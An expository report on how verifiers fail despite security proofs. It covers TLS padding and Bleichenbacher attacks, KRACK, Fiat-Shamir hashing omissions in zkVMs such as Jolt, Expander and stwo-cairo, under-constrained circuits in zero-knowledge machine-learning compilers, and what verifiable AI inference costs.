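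*Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure*, by Ronen, Paterson and Shamir, later reported another attack on s2n, along with attacks on GnuTLS, mbed TLS and wolfSSL. All four libraries were fully patched, but they had made the timing nearly constant instead of following OpenSSL's more laborious approach. The attacks measured the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on one machine share. It can reveal what data another program has been using. About 10% of TLS connections still used CBC at the time.

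### POODLE and the obsolete version

SSL 3.0 (1996) has weaker padding than TLS. Only the last byte has a prescribed value, and the MAC does not cover the padding. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed that an attacker could replace a final block of padding with an earlier block of the same encrypted data. The server would accept the altered message about once in 256 times, and each acceptance revealed one byte of the secret.

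This attack works even if the server rejects every invalid message with the same error and in the same time. The central step of Krawczyk's proof fails for SSL 3.0 because its padding lets an attacker produce a new encrypted message that the receiver accepts. Möller and colleagues saw no reasonable workaround and recommended abandoning SSL 3.0.

Hardly anyone needed SSL 3.0 by then, but many clients would still use it. When a connection attempt failed, they tried again with an older version, because some old servers handled newer versions badly. The handshake protects the choice of version only within a single attempt, so an attacker could make attempts fail until the client tried SSL 3.0. A proof about one handshake does not cover these retries. Möller and colleagues recommended that clients mark each such retry with a special value, so that an updated server that supports a newer version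 can refuse the connection.

### Bleichenbacher's attack and its return

Padding had caused trouble in the handshake even earlier. In the older variant, the client encrypts a secret with the RSA public key in the server's certificate, using a padding format called PKCS #1 v1.5. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher discovered that servers' error messages revealed whether the padding was valid after decryption. By sending many altered versions of a recorded encrypted secret, an attacker could recover the secret and read the whole connection.

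The designers of TLS kept the padding format and added countermeasures to the standard, then added more complicated ones when researchers found the first incomplete. In *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young call the relevant part of the TLS 1.2 standard incredibly complex and are not surprised that programmers got it wrong. In 2017 they found vulnerable servers on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook and PayPal, and vulnerable products from at least seven vendors, among them Cisco, F5 and Citrix.

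They needed only small variations on the 1998 attack. Besides different error messages, they watched for timeouts, reset connections and duplicated alerts. The flaw was detectable on some servers only when the tester left out the last messages of the handshake. To demonstrate the flaw, the team signed a message with Facebook's private key. The attack lets an outsider use the key without obtaining it, so, unlike after Heartbleed, operators did not have to replace their certificates.

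Böck and colleagues advised operators to turn off RSA encryption instead of trying to perfect the countermeasures. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told them that only about 1% of its connections used RSA encryption, and TLS 1.3, published in 2018, does not support it. Even so, a server with no flaw of its own can be exposed if it shares a key with a vulnerable one. Variants based on timing also continue to appear. According to an advisory copied by the database Ecosyste.ms, s2n had a small timing difference of this kind up to version 1.4.15, although nobody had demonstrated a practical attack on it.

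### KRACK and the moment a key goes into use

Wi-Fi provides a similar case that doesn't involve padding. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for the standard behind WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. The proof included the four-way handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. He and colleagues even considered several strategies for recovering from failures.

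In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK (key reinstallation attack). Both sides of the handshake derive the key from a shared secret and two random numbers. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key, meaning it starts using it, and sets a counter to zero. It encrypts each piece of data with the key and the next value of the counter, which must never repeat under the same key. If the access point receives no reply to its third message, it sends the message again, and the device reinstalls the key and resets the counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the reply.

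The attacker does not learn the key, and the two sides still agree on it, so a theorem about agreeing on a secret key remains true. But repeated counter values let the attacker decrypt traffic and, with one of WPA2's encryption options, forge it in both directions. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) point out in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that the standard distinguishes between deriving a key and installing it. Their model of WPA2 was the first detailed enough to detect KRACK.

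The first repairs failed here too. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and the IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. Cremers and colleagues then modelled the handshake together with message retransmission, key renewal and a sleep mode, which looked irrelevant to security but turned out to matter. They also let the attacker exploit a repeated counter, which earlier models of this kind had excluded by treating encryption as perfect. Without countermeasures, their model reproduces the known attacks. They used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to prove that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret against a much larger class of attacks.

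### Putting failures into the model

Cryptographers responded in part by giving the attacker in their models more power. In a chosen-ciphertext model, the attacker may submit any encrypted message except the target and see what decryption returns. This covers much of what a real server discloses, but the model may still treat decryption as a single step. The padding format that replaced the one Bleichenbacher attacked had a proof in such a model, and in 2001 Manger broke it using an error that occurred between the decryption and the integrity check. To cover this attack, a model has to include the separate errors and when each occurs.

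The 2011 proof for TLS assumed that the attacker could not tell failures apart. This turned out to be false in practice, but because the assumption was explicit, researchers knew what to test. Krawczyk's earlier theorem gave programmers no such condition to check because its model did not include padding errors.

The other response was to change the design so that implementers have less to get right. Vaudenay first thought that adding an unkeyed hash of the padded message before encryption would be enough, but David Wagner found an attack on that too. Vaudenay finally recommended padding first, authenticating and encrypting the padded message, and checking its authenticity before looking at the padding. In a 2002 paper, John Black and Hector Urtubia recommended making authenticated encryption the standard goal. It combines secrecy and protection against alteration in a single scheme that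 returns either the message or a failure, so programmers who use it do not choose the order of the steps.

TLS 1.2 introduced authenticated encryption in 2008, but few programs supported it when Lucky Thirteen appeared five years later. AlFardan and Paterson hoped that their attack would speed up its adoption. TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption. Authenticated encryption removes the choice that led to padding oracles, but the surrounding protocol must still ensure that AES-GCM, the best-known scheme, never repeats a counter value under the same key. The WPA2 option that suffered most from KRACK was a version of AES-GCM.

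### What a rejection may disclose

The designers of any scheme that checks AI workloads have to ask what a rejection, an error or a delay reveals, to whom, and whether the proof's model includes that leak. If a customer checks a model with public weights, there may be little to reveal beyond the customer's own data. The question is harder when the software handles secret weights, and hardest when the parties are rival states.

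Hiding all detail also has a drawback, because an honest prover whose claim fails will want to know why. The specification therefore has to state which details a rejection may contain and who may see them. Otherwise each programmer will decide that when writing the error messages.

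## Errors in the verifiers of cryptographic proofs of computation

Errors in programs that check cryptographic proofs of computation have mostly led them to accept false claims, rather than leak secrets as padding oracles did. Several programs have accepted proofs of false claims even though the protocols they implemented had soundness theorems. Since at least 2012, programmers have repeatedly made the mistake of leaving a value out of a hash. Most of the known cases come from blockchains, where such proofs protect money, but developers of AI proof systems have reused some of the same software.

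### Checking a long computation with a few random questions

The matrix check in the first section deals with a single multiplication. To prove that a whole program ran correctly, the prover first records every step of the run in a large table called the trace, which lists what the processor held and what it read from and wrote to memory. The prover then sends a commitment, a short fingerprint of the table that prevents anyone from changing an entry later. The protocol expresses the processor's rules as equations between entries and combines these equations into a few claims about sums over very large tables. The verifier checks the sums without seeing the tables or repeating the run.

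Many systems do this with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the table holds the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the prover claims that they add up to 17. The two halves of the table add up to 8 and 9, so the prover sends the line 8 + X, which equals 8 at X = 0 and 9 at X = 1. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17, then picks a random number, say 10, where the line equals 18. The prover must now show that a table half the size adds up to 18. Each new entry is the value at X = 10 of the line through two old entries, one from the first half at X = 0 and its counterpart from the second half at X = 1. So 3 and 2 become −7, 5 and 7 become 25, and the total is 18.

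A prover who falsely claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. A table with about a million entries shrinks to a single number in 20 rounds, and the verifier checks that number against the commitment. If the verifier picks from *p* possible numbers each time, a false total goes undetected with probability at most 20/*p*. With the prime Solberg uses, that is about 1 in 107 million, and practical systems pick from much larger ranges.

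The argument fails if the prover can predict the verifier's choice, because the prover could then send a false line that meets the true one at that point. Cryptographers therefore describe these protocols as a conversation in which the prover sends a message, the verifier answers with a random number called a challenge, and the prover has to continue from there. The soundness proofs assume that the prover commits to each message before the next challenge exists.

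### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

An interactive proof is inconvenient because the verifier has to be online while the prover works, and a third party who reads the exchange later cannot know that the two sides didn't agree on the challenges in advance. The Fiat-Shamir transform, introduced in 1986, removes the interaction. The prover computes each challenge by hashing the transcript, which is everything sent so far, and the verifier recomputes the same hashes. A good hash function gives unpredictable results, so the prover should have no more control over the challenges than in the interactive version. Sable uses this transform, which makes the proof a file that anyone can check at any time.

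Schnorr's protocol is the usual textbook example. The public numbers *g* and *h* satisfy *h* = *g*ˣ, in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *h*. The prover wants to show that they know *x* without revealing it.

1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends *u* = *g*ʳ.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c*.
3. The prover sends *z* = *r* + *cx*, and the verifier accepts if *g*ᶻ = *u* × *h*ᶜ.

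An honest prover always passes, because *g* to the power *r* + *cx* equals *g*ʳ times (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. The random *r* hides *x*. The protocol is sound because anyone who could answer two different challenges *c* and *c*′ for the same *u*, with *z* and *z*′, could calculate *x* as (*z* − *z*′)/(*c* − *c*′). Anyone who doesn't know *x* can therefore answer at most one challenge, and with 2¹²⁸ possible challenges they have almost no chance of receiving it.

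With the Fiat-Shamir transform, *c* becomes the hash of *g*, *h* and *u*. If a programmer hashes only *u*, the program still works for honest provers. But *h* no longer affects the challenge, so a dishonest prover can compute *c* first and then choose an *h* that satisfies the equation. The verifier would then accept a proof of knowledge from someone who does not know the secret. In general, every value in the verifier's check must go into the hash before the program draws the challenge.

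The rule has exceptions, which helps explain why people kept breaking it. Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, point out that leaving out *h* is harmless if someone else fixed it beforehand, as with a message signer's published key. The literature had long contained two versions of the transform, one that hashed the claim and one that did not, and few writers had distinguished them clearly.

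### Helios and Frozen Heart

Bernhard and colleagues found the weaker version in Helios, an online voting system. Voters in Helios encrypt their votes and attach a proof that each vote is legal. The administrators add up the encrypted ballots and prove that they decrypted the total correctly. In all these proofs, Helios hashed only the prover's first message. Administrators who colluded could have cast a single ballot with any number of votes for one candidate, or prevented a result while appearing to behave honestly, and normally nobody would have noticed. The International Association for Cryptologic Research was among the organisations that had used Helios to elect officers. The repair was to hash more values, and Bernhard and colleagues proved that this version of the transform is secure if the hash function behaves as a perfectly random one. The case has become a standard teaching example,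 still used in *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting.

Ten years later the same mistake was widespread in much more complicated proof systems. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) lists seven affected software projects and names the flaw Frozen Heart. The programmers who implemented Bulletproofs had followed the original paper, which recommended an insecure way of computing the hash. The PlonK paper told readers to hash the "transcript" without specifying its contents exactly, and several teams guessed wrong. Most other papers gave only the interactive protocol and mentioned in passing that the Fiat-Shamir transform would remove the interaction. In the terms used here, most of these mistakes were specification errors.

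Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) then surveyed open-source code and found 36 faulty implementations of the transform across 12 proof systems. The Bulletproofs paper had been corrected by then, after more than four years, but the correction did not fix programs already written from it. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes the flaw in Incognito Chain, a blockchain for confidential payments, where an attacker could have created tokens at will, undetected.

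### The same omission in six systems

Several current systems are zkVMs (zero-knowledge virtual machines), which can prove that any program written for a certain kind of processor ran correctly. *Unfaithful Claims*, a report published by the security firm OtterSec in March 2026, describes Fiat-Shamir errors in six zkVMs and related proof systems. In each one, the verifier drew a challenge before hashing a value that the prover controlled and that a later check used. The table lists this value for each system and how long each team took to correct the code.

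| System | Value missing from the hash | Date of report | Date of fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals for its sumchecks | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | Under a week |
| Nexus | The balance of each component of the proof | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 | Under a week |
| Cairo-M | The program's inputs, output and final state | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 | Under a week |
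| Ceno | Results of its checks on memory and lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 | About 4 months |
| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | Under a week |

In Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64, the missing value was part of the claim being proved. In the other three, it was an intermediate result that the prover supplies during the proof and the verifier uses in a later equation. In all six, the prover could know the challenge before settling the value. OtterSec demonstrated the flaw with the claim that somebody had found a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that no counterexample exists, so a verifier that accepts a proof of this claim must be wrong.

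A forger needs neither luck nor a large computer to exploit this error, and fixing it took one or two lines of code in each system. Finding it was harder, because a reviewer has to trace every value through the whole verifier and check whether the prover could have chosen it late.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* offers four explanations for why six independent programs contained the same mistake. One is that academic papers usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol, where the order of messages is obvious, and leave each programmer to decide what goes into the hash. The gap can extend beyond code to the theorems. *On the Fiat-Shamir Security of FIOP-based Succinct Arguments*, a theoretical paper on a popular way of constructing such proofs, finds that earlier work had not proved the hashing step secure for this design, and supplies a proof.

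Another explanation is that modern systems consist of separate modules, and the people who write one module may assume that another hashes a given value. Jolt, for example, runs many sumchecks whose results feed into one another, so more than one part of the program handles an intermediate total. The state machine bugs in TLS had a similar cause.

Programmers are also tempted to save time by not hashing values that look safe to leave out. General-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it, according to *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), and every hash adds to that time. Some values can safely be skipped, but identifying them requires an understanding of every protocol involved, which the author of a single module may not have.

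The last explanation is that ordinary tests run an honest prover, which never chooses a value late. Apple's duplicated line escaped ordinary tests for the same reason. Randomly corrupting valid proofs doesn't help much either, because the altered value would have to satisfy an exact equation to expose the bug, and a random value almost never does. A programmer can run a more targeted test by changing one public value and checking whether the next challenge changes too. Trail of Bits recommends test vectors, which are published inputs with the correct results, because an implementation that hashes the wrong values would compute the wrong challenge and fail.

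Some libraries prevent part of the problem by automatically hashing every message that the verifier reads from the proof, so a programmer cannot forget to include one. Binius64 largely worked this way but still had the bug, because its public inputs and outputs reached the verifier separately from the proof.

OtterSec found the six errors by examining what it describes as a handful of systems, so other systems probably have them too. In 2025 the same kind of omission affected a system in live use, the blockchain Solana. According to Cantina, a security company, Solana's feature for confidential transfers left a value supplied by the prover out of the hash, which could have let a forger bypass the checks on fees. Solana's developers disabled the feature and patched the program. Cantina recommends that every operator keep a switch for disabling a flawed feature, because forged proofs look valid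 and the operator often cannot tell whether anyone has used the flaw.

### A flaw that arrived after the audit

Starknet, a blockchain that held about $400 million of its users' assets in July 2026, relies on proofs from a system called stwo-cairo. StarkWare, which developed stwo-cairo, had paid for an outside security audit and also had machine-checked proofs for some of the system's circuits, the sets of equations that represent the program. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that an AI system still found a way to make stwo-cairo's verifiers accept false claims.

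The proof consists of many components that pass values to one another. Each component keeps a balance of what it has sent and received, and the verifier checks that all the balances add up to zero. The hash did not include the balance of one component that handles memory, so a dishonest prover could set that balance to whatever made the total zero. Nexus had left out the same kind of value and corrected the error in October 2025. Both systems build on StarkWare's Stwo library, but each system hashed the balances in its own code, so fixing one did not fix the other.

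The auditor belongs to Axiom, a company that develops a competing zkVM called OpenVM. It consists of several AI agents that propose possible bugs, discard false alarms and try to confirm the rest. Nobody had directed it to this part of the code. It confirmed the bug by altering the prover to produce a proof of a multiplication with a wrong result, which the unmodified verifiers accepted. Both of Stwo-cairo's verifiers, one written in Rust and the other in Cairo, had the flaw.

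Axiom reported the bug on 5 June 2026, and StarkWare soon deployed a fix. Only authorised provers can submit proofs to Starknet, so a forger would have had to be one or take control of one to put users' assets at risk.

Sun first said that the bug had been there since the code became public and that the auditors, zkSecurity, had missed it. A correction in August withdrew this. The version that zkSecurity examined in July 2025 hashed the balance correctly and had a further check on it. StarkWare reorganised the code in June 2026 and removed both protections, and Axiom's tool found the problem within days. The audit had been right about the version it covered, but an audit, unlike a test suite, is not rerun each time the code changes.

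### When a real hash replaces the ideal one

Even a programmer who hashes every value in the right order assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one. The schemes from 2000 mentioned in the first section fail with any actual hash function, but cryptographers had designed them to fail, so practitioners could regard them as curiosities.

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the problem also affects a family of protocols designed for practical use and already deployed. These protocols are based on GKR, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's method for checking a computation layer by layer with sumchecks. They are sound when run interactively or with an ideal hash, but with any real hash function a dishonest prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

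The attack is possible because a real hash function is a short program, whereas a perfectly random function has no short description. The program whose run the prover is proving can therefore compute the hash, and with it the challenges that the prover will face. The prover must be able to choose such a program. The theorem that assumes an ideal hash does not rule out the attack because no program in its model can contain the hash, and correct code does not close this gap in the model.

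People disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the circumstances of the attack highly contrived and did not expect it to lead to real break-ins, though he accepted that it rules out a general proof that the transform is secure. The attack works on real protocols, but the attacker has to prove something about a strange program that no honest user would write. Operators who let strangers submit programs, as many blockchains do, cannot rule out such a program.

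Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to systems that first translate a program into equations and then prove something about the equations, and showed that it works on variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. He also proved that the attack fails if the prover and verifier compute the first challenge from the finished equations instead of from the program that generates them. The system's soundness then depends on the soundness of the underlying protocol for fixed equations. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, are working on a version of the Fiat-Shamir transform that would stay secure with a real hash function.

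For AI inference, the need for a safeguard such as Fenzi's depends largely on who chooses the program. A customer who checks replies from a published model knows in advance which computation the proof should cover, and the provider cannot insert anything. The verifier would need the safeguard if a developer could also choose the computation and keep it secret.

### Which of these systems serve AI inference

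Four of the systems with faulty verifiers have connections to proofs of AI inference, some closer than others.

Expander has the most direct one. Its developer, Polyhedra, uses it in zkPyTorch, a tool that turns ordinary AI models into provable programs. Polyhedra reports that proving a reply from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3 takes about 150 seconds per token (roughly a word) on one processor core. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) presents another tool that relies on Expander for both proving and checking, so far for simple image-recognition networks. It appeared on 23 October 2025, three months before Polyhedra corrected Expander. OtterSec tested only Expander, so its result does not show that anyone could have forged a JSTprove proof.

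Benno and colleagues adapted Jolt to AI models in Jolt Atlas and tried it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Jolt Atlas works directly on the model's operations instead of imitating a processor. It keeps Jolt's arrangement of linked sumchecks almost unchanged, and any system that reuses that arrangement has to hash the intermediate totals that Jolt originally left out. The Jolt Atlas paper appeared four months after Jolt fixed this error.

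They also describe DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs, as based on Ceno. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report that it proves every token of a reply, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and that the check takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. No one has reported Ceno's bug in DeepProve.

*Giza x S-two* (Doukhan, 2025), published on StarkWare's site, presents LuminAIR, a tool built on the Stwo library for proving machine-learning computations. LuminAIR's components keep balances like those in stwo-cairo, so its verifier has to hash them too. The tool's first planned use is a system that recommends news articles. Nexus, Cairo-M and Binius64 are general-purpose systems with no well-known use in AI.

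Anyone who builds on a proof library inherits its bugs and has to install its fixes. They also have to apply the hashing rule to their own claims, since the library cannot define what counts as a genuine reply for a customer. For a language model, they have to include the prompt, the reply, the customer's random value and the fingerprint of the weights in the hash before the first challenge.

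## Errors in turning a neural network into a provable circuit

A verifier can hash every value in the right order, check every equation correctly, and still accept a false result if the equations are wrong. A proof system shows only that the prover holds numbers that satisfy a set of equations called the circuit. The people and compilers that write the circuit have to make sure it describes the neural network.

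In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the term "witness" for the numbers that the prover holds. For a neural network, these include the weights and all the intermediate results of the calculation.

### From weights to whole numbers

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions. Proof systems compute with whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, so a compiler has to translate the model first. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that two such compilers, ezkl and zkml, multiply every number by a power of two and drop the remaining fraction.

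Additions and multiplications then carry over directly, but other operations need extra constraints. A range check proves that a number lies in a given interval. For a division, the prover supplies the quotient and the remainder, and the circuit checks them by multiplying back. For functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, the compiler precomputes a lookup table with the output for every permitted input, and the circuit requires each input-output pair to appear in it. *NanoZK* (2026) uses tables for 16-bit numbers, so each table needs 65,536 rows.

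*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a developer trained a model, reports that softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of the proving time for models with a little over a billion weights.

### One multiplication and one rounding

Suppose a weight is 0.75, its input is 2.6, and the compiler multiplies every number by 16 and drops any fraction. The weight becomes 12 and the input becomes 41 (from 41.6). Their product, 492, contains the factor 16 twice, so the circuit divides it by 16 to return to the common scale. The quotient is 30 and the remainder is 12. The result, 30, represents 30/16 = 1.875, while the exact answer is 1.95.

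An honest prover calculates the quotient *q* and the remainder *r* with ordinary arithmetic and puts them in the witness. The circuit then needs four constraints:

1. *v* = 12 × 41
2. *v* = 16*q* + *r*
3. *r* is a whole number from 0 to 15
4. *q* lies between 0 and a fixed limit

Without the third constraint, the prover can choose any quotient. For *q* = 50, the remainder −308 satisfies the second equation, since 800 − 308 = 492.

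The fourth constraint, an upper limit on *q*, is easier to overlook. Suppose the prime is 1,009, which is far smaller than any real system would use. Then *q* = 976 and *r* = 11 satisfy the first three constraints, because 16 × 976 + 11 = 15,627, which leaves 492 when divided by 1,009. Each of the 15 wrong remainders has a false quotient that satisfies them too. If the circuit limits *q* to at most 62, then 16*q* + *r* cannot exceed 1,007, so it can no longer wrap around the prime, and only *q* = 30 and *r* = 12 satisfy all four constraints.

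Large models come close to this limit even with the primes used in practice. Solberg notes that a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2²⁹, a quarter of Sable's prime, and that one of the sums in softmax can reach 2³⁰. He therefore gives bounds for every equation in Sable and proves that, within these bounds, the equations hold modulo the prime exactly when they hold for ordinary whole numbers, and each building block of the circuit has exactly one valid output.

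Lookup counts can wrap around too. The proof checks that the circuit looked up each value as often as the table supplied it, but only modulo *p*, so a value missing from the table would go undetected if the circuit looked it up exactly *p* times. Running 16,384 tokens through Sable's 32-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*, so Sable splits them into batches of at most 2³⁰ and counts each batch separately.

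### Circuits with too few constraints

A circuit is under-constrained if it accepts a witness that the original program would never produce. Even a perfect proof system can then prove a false result. Its soundness theorem still holds, because the prover has numbers that satisfy the circuit's equations, but the theorem doesn't cover the translation of the program into those equations.

An ordinary program can divide *v* by 16 in one line. In many circuit languages, the programmer has to write one instruction that calculates the quotient for the witness and others that constrain it. If the programmer forgets the constraints, the program still gives correct answers whenever the prover is honest. An over-constrained circuit instead rejects honest results. *zkFuzz* (2025), a paper on testing circuits, mentions a bug of this kind in RISC Zero, which it calls the most widely used zkVM.

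Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities that auditors and developers reported between 2018 and 2024 in systems using SNARKs, a common family of short proofs. They sorted the vulnerabilities by the layer of the system that contained the fault.

| Layer | What it does | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | States the computation as equations | 99 |
| Backend | Produces and checks the proofs | 23 |
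| Integration | Connects the proofs to an application | 13 |
| Frontend | Compiles source code into equations | 6 |

Of the 141 vulnerabilities, 124 affected soundness, 14 affected completeness and 3 leaked secret data. Of the 99 circuit faults, 95 were under-constrained circuits. In 34 of the 99, the programmer had wrongly translated the program's logic into constraints. Another 25 lacked constraints on a component's inputs, and 14 had a value the programmer calculated but never constrained. Some programmers had deliberately left out input checks to make the circuit faster, expecting whoever used the component to add them. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly reported malicious attack that exploited such a fault.

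The counts depend on where people looked. Most of the circuit faults came from paid security audits, mainly of blockchain projects. Those audits reported no compiler faults, and all six in the table came from the projects' own bug trackers. The low number of compiler faults is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the compilers were.

### Testing compilers with false witnesses

*Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) tests the compilers, libraries and provers of four circuit languages (Circom, Corset, Gnark and Noir). Its tool generates a small random program and runs it on two inputs with different outputs. It then builds a false witness from the input of one run, the output of the other, and a mixture of intermediate values from both. A deterministic program has only one output for each input, so a correct system must reject this witness. The tool doesn't need a second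 implementation to compare against.

Random changes to a valid witness would rarely expose a missing constraint, because they usually violate an unrelated one. The tool therefore tries to make the two runs differ only from a single point onwards, which leaves most constraints satisfied.

The team found 13 bugs across all four languages. Five affected only soundness, six affected only completeness and two affected both. One of the soundness bugs was in a function in Noir's standard library that returns a point on an elliptic curve, along with a flag that marks one exceptional point. The circuit constrained the point's coordinates but did not tie the flag to them, so a prover could change the flag and make the rest of the program take the wrong branch. Another soundness bug in Noir earned a bounty of $70,000. Developers have fixed six of the seven bugs that affect soundness. The seventh is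 in a part of Corset that nobody uses in production.

The team also ran an older testing tool, which checks only honest runs, for the same length of time. It found none of the soundness failures that the false witnesses revealed.

The new method also misses bugs. In ten week-long searches for five bugs that the team had first found through false witnesses, two turned up every time, one nine times, one once, and one never. The method cannot detect errors that the compiler makes consistently, because it needs a contradiction to work from. For example, one bug in Noir deleted certain type conversions before the program ran, so both of the supposedly correct runs already followed the wrong program.

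### How ezkl and zkml check their numbers

A bug in a compiler can affect every model it compiles, but the developers can fix it in one place. EZKL's *Security* page argues that a compiler should eventually be less prone to producing under-constrained circuits than a person writing them by hand, though it warns that ezkl is still under active development. Hand-written components do have a poor record of missing constraints. Xue and colleagues found that circomlib-ml, a commonly cited Circom library for machine learning, omits checks that soundness requires, and they had to add them before using it in experiments.

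Both ezkl and zkml build a circuit from ready-made components, one for each operation in the network, and give each component all the checks it would need on its own. In zkml, every component contains its own range checks. In ezkl, the components share one range-checking service, and the circuit splits each large number into digits from 0 to 16,383 so that the service can check them one at a time.

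Many of these checks are redundant. If one component limits a number to between 0 and 100 and the next limits the same number to between 0 and 50, the first check is unnecessary. Xue and colleagues could remove up to 48.7% of a circuit's constraints without changing what it accepts. Redundant constraints slow down proofs, so developers have good reason to remove them.

It is hard to tell which constraints are safe to remove, as an example from their paper shows. Suppose a circuit requires that *x* + *y* = 10 and that *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the sum and the other check imply it. A programmer who confirms this for each check separately and then deletes both leaves a circuit that accepts *x* = −5 and *y* = 15.

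Their tool avoids this by removing one check at a time. It first works out what the constraints imply about each number and records which constraints led to each conclusion. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, and it rejects circular arguments. In the example, it would remove the check on *x* and keep the check on *y*. The tool also discards any conclusion that might fail because numbers wrap around the prime. Xue and colleagues proved the argument in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and a separate program checks the list of removals for each circuit.

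They tested the tool on 13 circuits for small networks. On average it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%. The largest saving was for BERT-tiny, a single-layer language model, whose proving time with ezkl fell from about 80 minutes to about 22. As a further check, they gave five smaller circuits to a general-purpose logic solver that looks for exact answers. Within a day it finished only the smallest, which took 11.4 hours. It chose the same constraints as their tool, which had taken 0.06 seconds.

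The theorem guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original, so any necessary check that ezkl or zkml left out is missing from both. The theorem applies to a mathematical model of the constraints, so the code that reads the circuit from the compiler and writes out the smaller one still has to be correct.

Trail of Bits audited ezkl in March 2025 in a review that took 11 weeks of work, but its catalogue entry, *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025), gives no findings. According to Zkonduit's *EZKL*, the project's main page, the audit covered version 21.0.0, though the project's security page still described the software as unaudited. Trail of Bits' *Axiom Halo2 Libraries* (2023) reports 29 issues in a different set of components built on Halo2, the proof system that ezkl also uses. One of the three most serious was an under-constrained circuit.

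### The model in the proof and the model in use

A circuit with every necessary constraint still proves only the output of the rounded model. Providers normally serve a floating-point model, often with 16-bit numbers, and the two can give different answers. Zkonduit warns that ezkl's outputs may differ slightly from those of the original model in Python. In a language model, a slight difference can change the next word, and every later word depends on it.

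Solberg compared Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on text from Wikipedia. The two versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of that increase came from rounding to 8 bits the numbers used in attention, the step that relates each word to earlier ones. FlashProve's whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick gave a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

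If Sable's disagreements were independent from token to token, only about 5% of 20-token passages would match on every token. The share is probably higher for a model's own replies, which tend to be easier to predict than encyclopedia text. Even so, a provider could not expect to prove replies from the 16-bit model with Sable, and would have to serve the whole-number version instead.

The whole-number version is roughly as capable as the original. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg found that it scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These averages don't show that the two versions behave the same way on any particular prompt. Solberg states that Sable's proofs don't involve the original model, and that a provider must therefore report the whole-number version's accuracy.

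If safety testers examined the 16-bit model, a valid proof about its whole-number version would not show that the public is using the model they examined. The testers would have to test the whole-number version. A regulation that treated the two as the same model would contain a specification error, which a correctly written circuit would not fix.

The specification must also define how much of a reply the proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random sampling of tokens.

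### What a proof costs

Sable proves a 4,096-token run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Proving a run four times as long takes 398 seconds. The shorter proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve's model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 sequences at once. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes and hide the weights.

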